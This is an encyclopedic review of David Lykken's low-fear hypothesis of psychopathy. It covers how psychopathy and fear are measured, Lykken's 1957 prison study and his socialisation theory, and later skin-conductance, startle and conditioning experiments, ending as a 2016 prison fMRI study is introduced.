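# Lykken's low-fear hypothesis of psychopathy and the dispute over boldness

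## What psychopathy and fear mean, and how each is measured

Psychopathy is a personality pattern of callousness, manipulation and reckless or antisocial conduct, though researchers still dispute which traits define it. In 1957 the American psychologist David Lykken published an experiment on young offenders, and from it he developed the low-fear hypothesis. He proposed that a weak innate capacity for fear is the root of primary psychopathy, the type closest to the classic clinical picture. Researchers have argued ever since over whether psychopathic people really feel less fear or learn it less readily. They have also argued over whether boldness, the confident and stress-resistant side of fearlessness, is part of psychopathy or a healthy trait that some researchers have wrongly included.

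Both arguments depend heavily on how psychopathy and fear are measured, and neither term is used consistently across studies. For example, a psychologist who rates prisoners from their files and one who gives students a questionnaire may both publish on "psychopathy" despite having studied quite different people.

### The clinical picture and the psychiatric diagnosis

The modern picture of psychopathy comes from the American psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley, whose book *The Mask of Sanity* (1941) described patients committed for hospital treatment. A composite patient based on Cleckley's criteria might be a thirty-four-year-old man whose family has committed him after he wrote a series of bad cheques. The admitting doctor finds him clever and likeable, with no delusions and no visible worry about his coming court date. He convincingly tells his wife he is sorry, and that afternoon he borrows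 money from an orderly with no thought of paying it back. He has walked out of four good jobs and can't say why. He has never seriously hurt anyone. It takes months to see that he makes no plans, feels no remorse, and does not love the people who keep rescuing him.

In the introductory chapter *Psychopathy*, the psychologist Christopher Patrick sorts Cleckley's 16 criteria into signs of apparent stability (charm, absence of nervousness), deviant behaviour, and impaired feeling for others. Cleckley thought most of the harm psychopaths do came from impulsive self-centredness. Other writers of the period, who studied criminals, described someone colder and crueller. Each of today's instruments tends to reflect either Cleckley's calm, feckless psychopath or the vicious one.

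Antisocial personality disorder, often confused with psychopathy, is a psychiatric diagnosis based mainly on a history of rule-breaking and irresponsible behaviour. It entered the American diagnostic manual, the DSM, in 1980, when the manual's editors wanted criteria that different clinicians would apply in the same way. The criteria begin with fighting, lying, stealing or truancy in childhood and continue with the adult equivalents. Cleckley's patient would not qualify for the diagnosis if he had been a well-behaved boy. Many people who do qualify are not psychopathic. *Impaired processing of threat in psychopathy*, a review of studies on male offenders, treats those with psychopathy as a subgroup of the men who have the disorder, one that starts offending younger and commits a disproportionate share of the violence.

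Primary psychopathy is the bold, impulsive, low-anxiety type, and Lykken's hypothesis is only about this type. Secondary psychopathy combines high anxiety with very high impulsivity and aggression. Patrick notes that both types are found among offenders with high psychopathy ratings.

### Three instruments

The standard instrument in prisons and forensic hospitals is the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), which the Canadian psychologist Robert Hare originally developed for use in prisons. Hare (1985), in *Checklist for the Assessment of Psychopathy in Criminal Populations*, started from 100 traits and behaviours that clinicians used to judge people against Cleckley's criteria, used statistical analysis to cut them to 22, and tested the resulting checklist on 143 inmates. The current version has 20 items.

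In *Psychopathic traits modulate brain responses to drug cues in incarcerated offenders*, a fairly typical prison study, trained researchers based PCL-R ratings on each person's institutional records and a semi-structured interview about their life and relationships. The rater scores each item 0 (absent), 1 (possibly or partly present) or 2 (definitely present), for a total between 0 and 40. The manual recommends a diagnosis of psychopathy at 30, though Scandinavian studies have used 25.

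The items fall into two groups. Factor 1 covers interpersonal and affective traits, which *Psychopathic traits among a consecutive sample of Finnish pretrial fire-setting offenders* lists as superficial charm, a grandiose sense of self-worth, pathological lying, manipulation, lack of remorse, shallow affect, lack of empathy, and failure to accept responsibility. Factor 2 covers lifestyle and antisocial conduct, such as impulsivity, a parasitic way of life, and early behaviour problems.

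No PCL-R item covers fearlessness or absence of anxiety, although Cleckley had put absence of nervousness near the top of his list. *Psychophysiological Investigation of Psychopathy* (2026), a review of Hare's legacy, argues that the items for shallow affect, callousness and need for stimulation capture low fear indirectly. That may be so, but a rater could give full marks on all three to a man who is terrified of needles. The lack of a fear item is useful for research because it means that a link between PCL-R scores and weak fear in the laboratory is a discovery, not something built into the scoring.

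Lilienfeld and Andrews (1996) were dissatisfied with prison-bound measures of psychopathy. In *Development and Preliminary Validation of a Self-Report Measure of Psychopathic Personality Traits*, they introduced the Psychopathic Personality Inventory (PPI), a questionnaire for people outside prison that measures personality without counting crimes. They began with a deliberately overinclusive list of traits that earlier writers had tied to psychopathy, including Lykken's fearlessness, and wrote items that sounded fairly normal and didn't mention antisocial acts. They tested the items on three samples of introductory psychology students, about 1,100 people in all, and kept those that correlated with one another. One of the eight resulting subscales, Fearlessness, measures a lack of anticipatory anxiety about harm together with an eagerness for risk. Answering "false" to "Making a parachute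 jump would really frighten me" raises a person's score on it.

Later researchers found that seven of the eight subscales group into two broad dimensions. Fearless dominance combines social confidence, fearlessness and immunity to stress, and it has become the main questionnaire measure of boldness. Self-centred impulsivity covers egocentricity, blaming others, rebelliousness and lack of planning. The two dimensions are uncorrelated, whereas the two factors of the PCL-R correlate at about .5. Coldheartedness, the eighth subscale, fits neither dimension, so many studies have dropped it from their analyses, as Berg, Hecht and colleagues (2015) point out in *Examining the Correlates of the Coldheartedness Factor of the Psychopathic Personality Inventory–Revised*. Because Coldheartedness is the subscale most directly about lack of empathy and guilt, studies that report only the two broad dimensions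 leave out a good part of what most people mean by "psychopath".

The triarchic questionnaire puts callousness back in. It follows the triarchic model of Patrick, Don Fowles and Robert Krueger, which describes psychopathy by three traits:

- Boldness is social dominance, emotional resilience and venturesomeness taken together.
- Meanness is callous and exploitative disregard for others.
- Disinhibition is poor control of impulses and of negative emotion.

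*Operationalizing the Triarchic Conceptualization of Psychopathy* (Patrick, 2010) lists all 58 items of the triarchic questionnaire. Agreeing with "I get scared easily" lowers the boldness score, while agreeing with "I don't have much sympathy for people" raises meanness and "I jump into things without thinking" raises disinhibition. Students, members of the public and prisoners all fill it in. The questionnaire relies entirely on self-report, with no file review or interview to check the answers, and people who score high may be practised liars. The PPI has the same weakness, though its built-in scales reduce it slightly by detecting careless or bizarre answers.

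Estimates of how common psychopathy is also depend on the instrument. *Psychopathy* (2021), a medical primer with the same title as Patrick's chapter, puts the rate at about 1% of the general population and up to 25% of prisoners. In *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population*, Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues (2021) pooled samples totalling 11,497 adults and found a rate of 4.5%, though it varied with the measure used.

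### Five things called fear

Suppose a man walks past a gate and a dog lunges at it, barking. He notices the dog before he has thought about it. His palms sweat and his muscles tense. The next day the gate alone makes him uneasy, because he has learned what it signals. If asked, he can say that he feels afraid. He may also have always been easily frightened by things like dogs, heights and angry bosses, or hardly frightened by anything.

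Fear can mean detecting a threat, the body's reaction to it, learning from a warning signal, the felt emotion, or a lasting temperament. These usually go together, but a person could detect a threat well and barely sweat, or sweat heavily and report feeling fine. Temperament is the broadest of the five because it is a tendency across years and situations, and people vary in it by degree. *The risks of unconcern*, a review of people with low sensitivity to threat, notes that researchers find them among apparently law-abiding citizens as well as among offenders.

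Anticipatory anxiety is fear felt, or shown by the body, while waiting for something unpleasant. Some writers treat it as central to fear. *What can we learn about emotion by studying psychopathy?* defines fear as the state that accompanies the anticipation of an aversive outcome and promotes avoidance and escape. Other researchers distinguish fear from anxiety, which is one reason two studies of "fear" in psychopathy can disagree without either being wrong.

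### What happens in the laboratory

Fear conditioning means learning to react with fear to a neutral signal because something unpleasant has followed it. In one session from *Fear conditioning of SCR but not the startle reflex requires conscious discrimination*, the participant sat at a screen in a sound-dampened room with electrodes attached. The experimenter raised the strength of an electric shock in steps until the participant called it uncomfortable but not painful. Two abstract patterns then appeared in random order, eight times each, for eight seconds at a time. A shock to the wrist always came seven and a half seconds after one pattern appeared, but never came with the other. The participant rated how strongly they expected a shock throughout.

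The researcher needs the second, safe pattern for comparison because people differ in how much they sweat, and anyone wired to a shock machine is on edge. A large difference between the reactions to the warning signal and the safe one means that the person has learned. Most laboratories that study fear conditioning in humans use this design, according to *Don't fear 'fear conditioning'* (Lonsdorf, Menz and colleagues, 2017), a methods guide from fourteen European groups. In many sessions, the researcher later presents the warning signal without the shock, and the reaction usually fades. Hare introduced a simpler procedure in 1965 that involves no learning and measures only anticipatory anxiety. The person watches a countdown to a shock or other unpleasant event while the researcher records how much the body reacts.

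Researchers very often record the skin conductance response, a brief rise in the skin's electrical conductivity caused by sweating. Two electrodes, usually on the palm, pass a very weak current across the skin. When arousal rises, sweat fills the ducts of the sweat glands and the current passes more easily. Only the sympathetic nervous system, which readies the body for action, controls these glands, so the recording is a good index of arousal.

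Skin conductance is a poor measure of fear in particular. Sweat responses also follow deep breaths, movement and anything new, and pleasant excitement produces them as readily as dread does. *Let Complexity Bring Clarity*, a study of mental workload, gives a rate of one to three spontaneous responses a minute in people at rest. In a conditioning session, skin conductance therefore shows the body's reaction and, through the comparison with the safe signal, learning, but it cannot show what the person felt.

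The startle test measures how hard people blink at a sudden loud noise, a reflex that is stronger when they are already under threat. Patrick compares it to hearing a trash can tip over while walking alone down a dark alley. In *Context conditioning in humans using commercially available immersive Virtual Reality*, the noise was a 50-millisecond burst through headphones. Sensors over the muscle that closes the eye recorded its peak activity between 20 and 120 milliseconds later, and the researchers subtracted the activity just before the noise.

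The threat can be a conditioned signal or an unpleasant picture. *Psychological impact of mass violence depends on affective tone of media content* used neutral photographs and press photographs of the Boston Marathon bombings, each shown for six seconds, with noise bursts at unpredictable moments. Startle potentiation is the increase in blink strength during the threatening material. Unpleasant pictures strengthen the blink relative to pleasant ones, whereas sweating does not distinguish between the two, so startle potentiation comes closer to measuring a defensive reaction. With ordinary pictures it measures the body's reaction to a threat in view, and with a conditioned signal it also measures learning.

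The two recordings can also differ within one session. In the shock-and-pattern study, conditioned skin conductance depended on whether the participant had consciously worked out which pattern was dangerous, but conditioned startle did not. A prisoner with a flat skin conductance trace may therefore have little fear, or he may not have been paying attention. The expectancy ratings help to distinguish these explanations, since they are the closest measure in such a session of whether he recognised the threat. Researchers have to ask participants about felt fear, and they usually measure temperament with a questionnaire like the PPI.

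### Reading a correlation

Most of the evidence on boldness, and much of the evidence on fear, consists of correlations. A correlation, written *r*, ranges from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two scores move together. Its square, called the shared variance, is the proportion of the variation between people on one score that a straight-line prediction from the other accounts for. The last column below assumes that both scores follow a bell curve.

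| Correlation | Shared variance | Of 100 people above average on one score, how many are above average on the other |
|---|---|---|
| .10 | 1% | 53 |
| .30 | 9% | 60 |
| .50 | 25% | 67 |

If there were no correlation, the last figure would be 50. So a correlation of .10 is barely noticeable in any individual case, .30 is a real but loose relationship, and even .50 leaves three quarters of the variance unexplained. For comparison, *Psychopathy and dangerousness*, which pooled data on about 77,000 people, found a correlation of .284 between psychopathy and measures such as violent reoffending and self-reported aggression. Courts and parole boards take this link very seriously, although it accounts for only 8% of the variance.

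Patrick notes that a questionnaire and an interview-based rating of the same trait typically correlate at only .4 to .6, because the methods differ. In his sample of 148 male prisoners, boldness alone correlated .20 with the total PCL-R score. The three triarchic scales together correlated .53 with it, which is about as high as one can expect from two different methods.

In the original PPI data from 515 students, Lilienfeld and Andrews found that Fearlessness correlated .29 with Stress Immunity and .26 with Social Potency, the two subscales later grouped with it as fearless dominance. It correlated more strongly, at .52, with Impulsive Nonconformity, which was later placed in the other dimension. Its correlation with Coldheartedness was .03.

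## Lykken's case that psychopathy begins with too little fear

The idea behind that Fearlessness subscale is some forty years older than the questionnaire. In the early 1950s Lykken was a graduate student at the University of Minnesota, planning a dissertation on the psychopathic personality. In *A Professional Autobiography*, he recalls that he probably picked up the hypothesis from one of his professors, Paul Meehl, who had got it from Stark Hathaway, a co-author of the MMPI, a personality questionnaire. He did not think to ask anyone how to test it. He persuaded the department to spend $350 on a chart recorder and began testing subjects at a prison. Months later he showed Meehl some of the tracings and asked how to turn them into numbers, but Meehl had never done anything like it either.

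Lykken published the study in 1957. Fowles (1998), in *SPR Award, 1998*, ranks it among the most famous dissertations ever published. Fowles, who later helped develop the triarchic model, was writing a prize citation and had reason to be generous, but his account of the experiment is clear and specific.

### Three tests of fear

Lykken began with inmates already diagnosed with sociopathic personality, the usual term at the time. He divided them into two groups of roughly twenty by how well they fitted criteria drawn from Cleckley. Those who fitted well formed the primary group, and those who fitted poorly formed a group he called neurotic. Fifteen people from outside prison, of similar age, intelligence and social background, served as controls.

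Lykken's first test was a questionnaire. Existing anxiety scales, such as the Taylor Manifest Anxiety Scale, mostly measured neuroticism, a tendency to worry and feel distressed. Lykken wanted to know whether fear changed what people would do, so each item paired something frightening or embarrassing with something merely tedious or unpleasant, and people chose which they would rather put up with. He later developed the test into the Activity Preference Questionnaire. Psych Web's *The Antisocial Personality* gives some pairs adapted from a 1982 version: making a parachute jump or cleaning flood mud out of the house, and asking someone to repay a debt or sleeping all night on the floor. People who repeatedly choose the frightening or embarrassing option score low on anxiety.

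The primary group scored lower than the controls. The neurotic group scored high on the Taylor scale. According to Fowles, scores on Lykken's questionnaire were also more closely related to weak skin responses in the second test than Taylor scores were.

That second test was fear conditioning, in which a buzzer warned of an electric shock. The primary group showed a smaller skin response to the buzzer than the controls did.

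The third test was a maze without walls, which Lykken built from pinball machine parts. At each of its 20 steps, the person had four choices. One was correct and led to the next step. The other three were errors, and one of them also delivered a shock. All three errors affected progress equally, so the shock was the only reason to prefer one to another. If a person ignored the shocks and spread his errors evenly, about a third of them would land on the shocked choice, but the share would be well below a third if he had learned to dread that choice.

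The primary group learned the correct route as quickly as the controls but were worse at avoiding the shocks. Psychologists call this a deficit in passive avoidance, which means learning to hold back an action that has been punished. The equal performance on the route suggests that the deficit was not due to boredom, slowness or lack of cooperation, which would have hurt performance on both.

Lykken also gave his subjects the MMPI, but the scores did not cleanly separate the groups. *The Association Between Antisocial Personality and Somatization Disorders* (Lilienfeld, 1992) cites the 1957 study as evidence that the MMPI cannot adequately distinguish primary from secondary psychopaths, while Cleckley's criteria can.

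### Weak points in the design

The groups were small, and the clearest differences were between the primary group and people who had never been in prison. Prisoners differ from students and other free people in many ways besides fear. They may have drunk more, slept worse, or had more practice at looking unbothered. A difference between the two groups of offenders would have been stronger evidence, since both had been arrested and imprisoned.

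The questionnaire result is also partly circular. Absence of nervousness is one of Cleckley's criteria, so sorting inmates by those criteria tends to put the calm ones in the primary group, and they would be expected to report less fear. The skin responses and the maze results are better evidence, because a clinician choosing inmates who looked calm could not have seen either.

The skin recordings were also problematic because Lykken made his own electrodes at a time when, as Fowles notes, nobody was sure how best to record electrical activity in the skin. He didn't publish a comparison of electrode types until 1959, and the standard method came from a paper he wrote with Peter Venables in 1971. The maze was limited too, because it punished errors only with shocks. Newman and Kosson (1986), in *Passive Avoidance Learning in Psychopathic and Nonpsychopathic Offenders*, cite a 1970 experiment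 in which psychopaths avoided errors as well as controls did when the penalty was losing money instead of a shock. If psychopaths had a general deficit in fear, they should have done worse than controls under either penalty.

An early attempt to extend the questionnaire result failed. Kahler (1969), in *Anxiety and Choice Behavior in Psychopathic and Nonpsychopathic Criminals*, turned Lykken's forced choices into real ones. He compared 25 psychopathic and 25 nonpsychopathic inmates, selected through nominations on Cleckley's criteria and his own reading of their records. Each man faced five pairs of tasks, one frightening and one tedious, matched for how unpleasant people found them, and knew he would have to carry out the tasks he picked. If psychopaths feel little fear in advance, they should have chosen the frightening tasks more often, but they did not. The groups also did not differ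 when choosing between an immediate and a delayed shock, or on Lykken's own questionnaire.

Five choices per man is a coarse measure that could easily have missed a modest difference. Kahler thought that the way he selected the inmates and his choice of anxiety measures could both have affected the outcome. His 25 men may not really have been primary psychopaths, as a defender of the hypothesis could argue, but the same argument could be made after any negative result. It would be more convincing if there had already been an agreed way to identify primary psychopaths. The weak skin response before a shock has been a more reliable finding, which Hare and others replicated many times.

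In his 1957 study, Lykken tested adults who had been breaking rules for years. He could show that they reacted weakly to a warning, but even a flawless version of the study could not have shown that they had been fearless as small children or that this fearlessness had led to their psychopathy. To make that case, he needed a theory of how children come to behave well.

### From a fearless child to a missing conscience

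Lykken set out his full theory in *The Antisocial Personalities* (1995). He defines socialisation as the sum of a person's acquired habits of conforming to the rules and expectations of their society. He treats it as the product of what the child is like at birth and of parenting, by which he means all the experiences that steer a child away from antisocial behaviour and towards helpful behaviour.

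Lykken's argument starts from inheritance. In *The Case for Parental Licensure*, Lykken (1998) estimates that genetic differences account for between 25% and 75% of the variation between people in most psychological traits that can be measured reliably. He also found evidence of genetic influence on bodily reactions in his own twin studies, where identical twins were very alike on several measures and fraternal twins hardly resembled each other at all. He conceded that nobody had done an adequate twin or adoption study of psychopathy itself, because pure cases are too rare. He relied instead on studies of criminality and antisocial personality, which gave heritabilities (the share of differences within a population that goes with genetic differences) of .30 to .40. These figures are indirect evidence at best, because psychopaths make up only a small part of those broader categories.

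Lykken also claimed that parents ordinarily rely heavily on punishment. He drew on a theory in which a small child, afraid of the large and powerful people around him, adopts their attitudes so that he can predict their reactions and stay out of trouble. Over time, the child comes to fear his own guilt as he once feared a scolding.

A child with little fear is much harder for his parents to discipline. Suppose a mother tells her son to stop hitting his sister. He ignores her, she raises her voice, he shouts back, and she tires and gives up. He has learned that resistance works. Lykken took this pattern from the psychologist Gerald Patterson, who observed it in families with aggressive children. Other children then tend to reject such a boy, he does badly at school, and he ends up among friends who reward the behavior his parents were trying to stop.

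These children don't inevitably become psychopaths. Lykken pointed out that, on every theory of psychopathy, they still respond to praise and pride. Clever parents can use praise to help a child form a self-image that he likes and wants to live up to. Lykken thought that with patience and luck, they may raise a hero.

Lykken claimed that relative fearlessness accounts for at least one variety of primary psychopathy. He recognised other types of psychopath, including a hot-tempered one, and said that many people who can wait calmly for a painful shock are not psychopaths. By the 1990s he also accepted a more technical version of the hypothesis from Fowles and the British psychologist Jeffrey Gray, in which the weakness lies in a brain system that holds back actions likely to end in punishment or failure.

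### A temptation, with fear at two strengths

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fourteen-year-old finds a phone on a bench in an empty changing room. He would gain 10 points by taking it and lose 40 if he were caught and punished. He multiplies the possible loss by its probability and by the strength of the fear he feels in advance, which is 1 for a boy with normal fear and 0.4 for a boy with reduced fear. He takes the phone if the gain exceeds the weighted loss.

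| Situation | Normal fear | Reduced fear |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 chance of being caught | 10 − 20 = −10 | 10 − 8 = +2 |
| 1 in 10 chance of being caught | 10 − 4 = +6 | 10 − 1.6 = +8.4 |
| 1 in 10 chance, plus certain guilt worth 15 | 10 − 4 − 15 = −9 | 10 − 1.6 − 6 = +2.4 |
| The same, plus 5 points of pride at stake | −14 | −2.6 |

In the first row, the two boys face the same temptation and the same risk, but only the one with reduced fear steals. In the second row, both steal. Fear of getting caught doesn't keep people honest when they are unlikely to be caught, so a society that relied on this fear alone would need many guards.

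Guilt changes this because it doesn't depend on a witness. Lykken counts guilt and shame as punishments that people inflict on themselves, and he holds that people avoid wrongdoing partly because they fear these punishments. The third row therefore multiplies guilt by the strength of fear as well, so guilt stops the first boy but not the second. Pride, in the last row, keeps its full value for both boys because it doesn't work through fear, and it is enough to make the less fearful boy leave the phone where it is.

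The example describes the years in which people form the habit of obeying rules. Few adults make calculations like these. Lykken thought that most adults obey the rules out of habit, and that crime peaks in late adolescence partly because the habit is not yet fixed.

The sums also depend on the punishment being unpleasant. In *Psychology and the Criminal Justice System*, Lykken describes an inmate from the 1957 study who pitched for the prison baseball team. He was paroled in the autumn, and in time for the spring season he broke a jeweller's window and stood there collecting rings and watches until the police came. He admitted that he was happier in prison. A man with an ordinary capacity for fear might have done the same if he wanted to go back, even though the act looks fearless.

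### Psychopath, sociopath and hero

Lykken used "psychopath" for people whose inborn temperament made them hard to socialise, and "sociopath" for people of more or less ordinary temperament whose parents had failed to socialise them. The two are opposite ends of one scale, and many offenders fall between them. The terms can confuse readers of the original experiment, because its title refers to "the sociopathic personality" but its primary group consists of people he would later have called psychopaths.

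Lykken illustrates the idea with a graph of three boys, which plots how well socialised each boy becomes against the competence of his parents. Pat, who has an easy temperament, will probably turn out all right even with rather poor parenting. Mike, who is hard to socialise, will probably become a psychopath unless his parents are unusually skilful or he finds strong encouragement elsewhere. Most boys lie between the two, and how they turn out depends a great deal on the quality of the parenting. Lykken believed that sociopaths greatly outnumbered psychopaths in American prisons, and went on to argue that the state should license parents.

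Lykken's two examples of fearless psychopaths show how hard it is to distinguish psychopaths from sociopaths. Christopher Boyce, the son of a retired FBI agent with a large and law-abiding family, sold secrets to the Soviet Union, escaped from a high-security prison and robbed a series of banks while on the run. He fits the definition of a psychopath well because his upbringing gives no obvious explanation for his crimes. Kody Scott joined a Los Angeles gang at twelve and shot his first victim the same night. He never knew his father and grew up among gangs, so he could equally be an example of a sociopath. Lykken classed him as a psychopath because he had been a fearless boy.

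Lykken thought that heroes come from the same starting point as Mike. In a 1982 magazine article he wrote that "the hero and the psychopath are twigs from the same branch", and he suggested that astronauts, mountain climbers and world leaders might share the psychopath's temperament. He described a friend who had spent his early years in reform school and then prison. The friend learned a building trade, started a successful business in his thirties and qualified as a commercial pilot. Lykken went flying with him, half expecting terrifying stunts, and watched him work through a safety checklist while the engine warmed up. The friend now saw himself as a skilled professional, and his old behaviour no longer suited that self-image.

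The story fits the theory, especially the part about pride, but it concerns one man, and nobody measured his fear at either stage of his life. Lykken's twin research helps a little more. Psych Web reports that he and his colleagues found several pairs of identical twins in which only one had a diagnosis of antisocial personality, so the same genes can lead to different lives. These pairs do not show that parenting made the difference. Any twins who grew up together had the same parents, and friends, injuries or luck may have caused the difference between them.

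### Does conscience depend on fear?

The link between fear and conscience is the weakest part of the argument, and some of the best evidence against it comes from Lykken himself. *The Antisocial Personalities* divides socialisation into three components: conscientiousness, prosociality, and willingness to work and take on adult responsibilities. Conscientiousness is the disposition to avoid antisocial behaviour, and it normally rests on fear of punishment and a practical judgement that crime doesn't pay. Prosociality covers affection, altruism and the ability to empathise. Lykken ties only conscientiousness to fear. He says prosociality grows when a child learns to empathise, enjoys affectionate relationships and has people to admire.

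Low fear could explain why Cleckley's patient isn't afraid to write a bad cheque, but it does not explain why he doesn't mind that his wife will have to pay it back. Lykken could explain this by saying that years of fighting wear away the affection between a fearless child and his parents. That is plausible, and it would mean that the coldness comes from how the family reacted to the child rather than directly from his lack of fear.

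In the third row of the changing-room example, guilt is a punishment the boy fears, so reduced fear shrinks it from 15 points to 6. Suppose instead that he feels bad because he imagines the owner searching for the phone. Guilt then keeps its full 15 points, the total for the boy with reduced fear is 10 − 1.6 − 15 = −6.6, and he leaves the phone alone, although his level of fear has not changed. Whether a fearless child can have a conscience therefore depends on whether guilt comes from fear of punishment or from concern for others, and an experiment with buzzers and shocks cannot settle that.

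Lykken's claim about pride weakens the premise further. If praise can turn a fearless child into a well-behaved adult, fear is only the usual route to a conscience, and how common that route is depends on how parents behave. Lykken's own childhood seems to have been an exception. In his autobiography he writes that he and his brothers did what their parents told them "not fearfully but out of respect for obvious authority". When he once protested indignantly to his mother, she looked mildly surprised and sent him to his room, and he went.

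He also thought that traditional societies, where the extended family helps to raise each child, socialise all but the most difficult children. His example was an Eskimo community in north-west Alaska studied by the anthropologist Jane Murphy. People there used the word *kunlangeta* for a man who lies, cheats, steals and ignores every reprimand, and they applied it to one of the 499 residents. The least fearful twentieth of such a community would be about 25 people. If Lykken was right about the one man, the other 24 or so had presumably been socialised. One village is weak evidence, and nobody there measured fear, but on Lykken's reading a fearless temperament seldom produced a psychopath.

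The strongest support for his premise came from the developmental psychologist Grazyna Kochanska, who found that skilful discipline at age two predicted a stronger conscience years later, except in the less fearful children. This suggests that one common method of teaching right and wrong depends on the child feeling some fear. It doesn't show that the less fearful children grew up without a conscience. In Lilienfeld and Andrews's student sample, fearless people were no more coldhearted than anyone else.

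## Whether psychopathic people show less fear in the laboratory

Low fear could explain why psychopathic people lack a conscience only if they feel less fear than other people. In the early 1960s, the experimental evidence that they do came mainly from Lykken's dissertation. Hare, who later wrote the Psychopathy Checklist, added to this evidence with an experiment in which participants waited through a countdown to an electric shock.

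### Waiting for a shock

In an early version of the test, Hare warned people that they would get a shock at the number 8, then showed them the numbers 1 to 12 one at a time. He compared ten people who scored high on the MMPI's Psychopathic Deviate scale with ten who scored low. As the 8 approached, the high scorers' skin conductance rose later, more slowly and less than the low scorers'. The timing of the rise matters as much as its size for Lykken's theory, because fear that comes at the last moment is little help to someone deciding whether to take a risk.

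The scale was a crude way to identify psychopaths. Lykken had found that the MMPI did not cleanly separate his two groups of offenders, so Hare's ten high scorers may have included some rather anxious people. But the result did not depend on that one scale. In 2004, Verona, Patrick and colleagues described weak skin responses before a shock or a loud noise as a consistent finding in this research.

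The weak response also depends on what the person stands to lose. In the 1970 experiment in which psychopaths avoided errors normally when the penalty was money, the experimenter also recorded sweating. Arnett and Smith (1992), in *Autonomic responsivity during passive avoidance in incarcerated psychopaths*, report that the primary psychopaths sweated less than controls before pressing a lever that might bring a shock or the word "wrong". When a wrong press would cost them money, the difference disappeared. These men could evidently become aroused before a possible penalty if they cared about it.

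In 1978 Hare and two colleagues reported that psychopathic prisoners' hearts sped up as an unpleasant event approached, even though their palms sweated comparatively little. If the prisoners had felt no fear at all, their hearts should not have sped up. Hare took the faster heartbeat as a sign that they had noticed the threat and were coping by shutting it out.

Arnett and Smith (1997) describe an explanation from Fowles that fits Lykken's hypothesis better. Fowles proposed that heart rate and sweating follow two different brain systems. Heart rate reflects the activity of a system that drives people towards rewards and towards actions that will get them out of trouble. Skin conductance, which rises with sweating, reflects a system that holds back behaviour likely to end in punishment. A psychopath with a normal first system and a weak second one would have a fast heart rate but sweat little.

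Both explanations depend on the heart-rate finding, which is doubtful. Verona and colleagues call the heart-rate results less consistent than those for sweating. In a 1992 experiment, Arnett and Smith expected prisoners with psychopathy to have a faster heartbeat than other prisoners after a punishment, but found a slower one. Neither that difference nor a drop in the number of skin responses quite reached statistical significance (a less than one-in-twenty probability that chance alone would produce so large a difference). The psychopathic prisoners learned to avoid punished responses as well as the others did, unlike the men in Lykken's maze.

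### Blinking at unpleasant pictures

People sweat from excitement as well as dread, so in 1993 Patrick, Margaret Bradley and Peter Lang measured the startle blink instead. They showed pleasant, neutral and unpleasant pictures to 54 imprisoned sexual offenders and set off sudden bursts of noise while the men were looking. They used interviews and prison files to classify the men as psychopathic, nonpsychopathic or in between.

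The nonpsychopathic and in-between men blinked least strongly during the pleasant pictures and most strongly during the unpleasant ones, as students do. The psychopathic men blinked less strongly during both pleasant and unpleasant pictures than during neutral ones, as though the unpleasant pictures merely interested them. But they rated the pictures much as the other men did and sweated about as much.

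The weak blink was associated with the affective features of psychopathy, not with antisocial behaviour as such, and much of the later work found the same pattern. The sample was unusual in consisting entirely of sexual offenders, but other laboratories also found weak or absent startle potentiation, including one that tested Spanish prisoners. Veit, Konicar and colleagues (2013) caution in *Deficient fear conditioning in psychopathy as a function of interpersonal and affective disturbances* that the effect depends strongly on how familiar and complex the pictures are. If changing the photograph can remove the deficit, a fearless temperament is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

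### Conditioning experiments in Germany

Lykken's theory is about a child who fails to learn from punishment, but looking at an unpleasant picture requires no learning. Herta Flor, Niels Birbaumer and colleagues tested learning more directly in a 2002 experiment in which a foul smell followed one of two neutral faces. The psychopathic participants showed little sign of emotional conditioning, although their brain waves suggested that they had no trouble taking in the faces. Flor also co-wrote *Fear conditioning in psychopaths* (Rothemund, Ziegler and colleagues, 2012), which acknowledges that the earlier study did not truly test fear, because bad smells may disgust people without frightening them.

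Birbaumer, Flor and colleagues therefore replaced the smell with pain and put ten psychopathic men and ten healthy men in a brain scanner. The healthy men learned to react to the face that preceded the pain. They sweated, and a circuit that includes the amygdala, a brain structure involved in learning about danger, became more active. The psychopathic men showed neither reaction, even though they knew which face meant pain and their brains registered the pain normally.

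Rothemund and colleagues repeated the experiment with more kinds of recording. Eleven psychopathic men, all on bail or parole, and 11 healthy men saw each of two faces 48 times during the learning phase. One face always ended with a shock to the finger. The psychopathic men neither sweated more nor blinked harder at that face. In healthy people, the stronger blink, known as conditioned startle, does not depend on consciously working out the pattern, so the agreement between the two measures makes it harder to attribute the result to the men missing the connection.

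To check whether the psychopathic men felt the shocks less, Rothemund and colleagues raised the current until each man found it moderately painful. The psychopathic men needed 4.8 milliamperes on average and the healthy men 4.5, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The two groups also began to feel pain, and could no longer tolerate it, at similar currents.

The comparison group is a bigger problem, because the healthy men had answered notices in a university and in local supermarkets, whereas everyone in the psychopathic group had a criminal record and met the criteria for antisocial personality disorder. A third group, made up of offenders without psychopathy, would have shown which of these differences mattered. Rothemund and colleagues also chose the psychopathic men for high Factor 1 scores, and the men's average PCL-R total of 24.7 was below the American cutoff of 30.

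Veit and colleagues, by contrast, tested only psychopathic offenders. Their 14 participants were long-term patients in two maximum-security forensic hospitals and scored between 25 and 34 on the PCL-R. The patients saw two men's faces, and a shock to the thumb followed one of them half the times it appeared. As a group, they identified the face paired with the shock but did not sweat more when they saw it than when they saw the other face.

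The more psychopathic men in the group showed a smaller difference in sweating between the two faces during the first half of the learning phase. This difference correlated −.76 with the total PCL-R score and −.66 with the score for affective traits such as shallow emotion and lack of empathy. The men with high affective scores nevertheless rated the dangerous face as more unpleasant. Veit and colleagues suggest that these men were either imitating a normal reaction or judging the threat intellectually, without the bodily response.

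These correlations are very large, but they come from only 11 of the 14 men, because equipment problems left the others without usable skin recordings. With 11 people, a measured correlation of −.66 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about −.1 to −.9. The relationship also weakened in the second half of the learning phase and was not significant over the whole phase. The text attributes the −.66 to the affective traits, but the paper's table of correlations places it under the first facet of the PCL-R, which the introduction defines as interpersonal. The table's columns may be in the wrong order, but the distinction between affective and interpersonal traits is the main point of the paper.

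### A contrary result from a Wisconsin prison

In *Psychopaths Show Enhanced Amygdala Activation during Fear Conditioning*, Schultz, Balderston and colleagues (2016) compared 19 men who scored 30 or more on the PCL-R with 31 who scored 20 or less, all from the same medium-security prison. The German experiments lacked this comparison. Each man lay in a scanner at the prison and watched two grey patterns, one of which always ended with a painful shock to the ankle.

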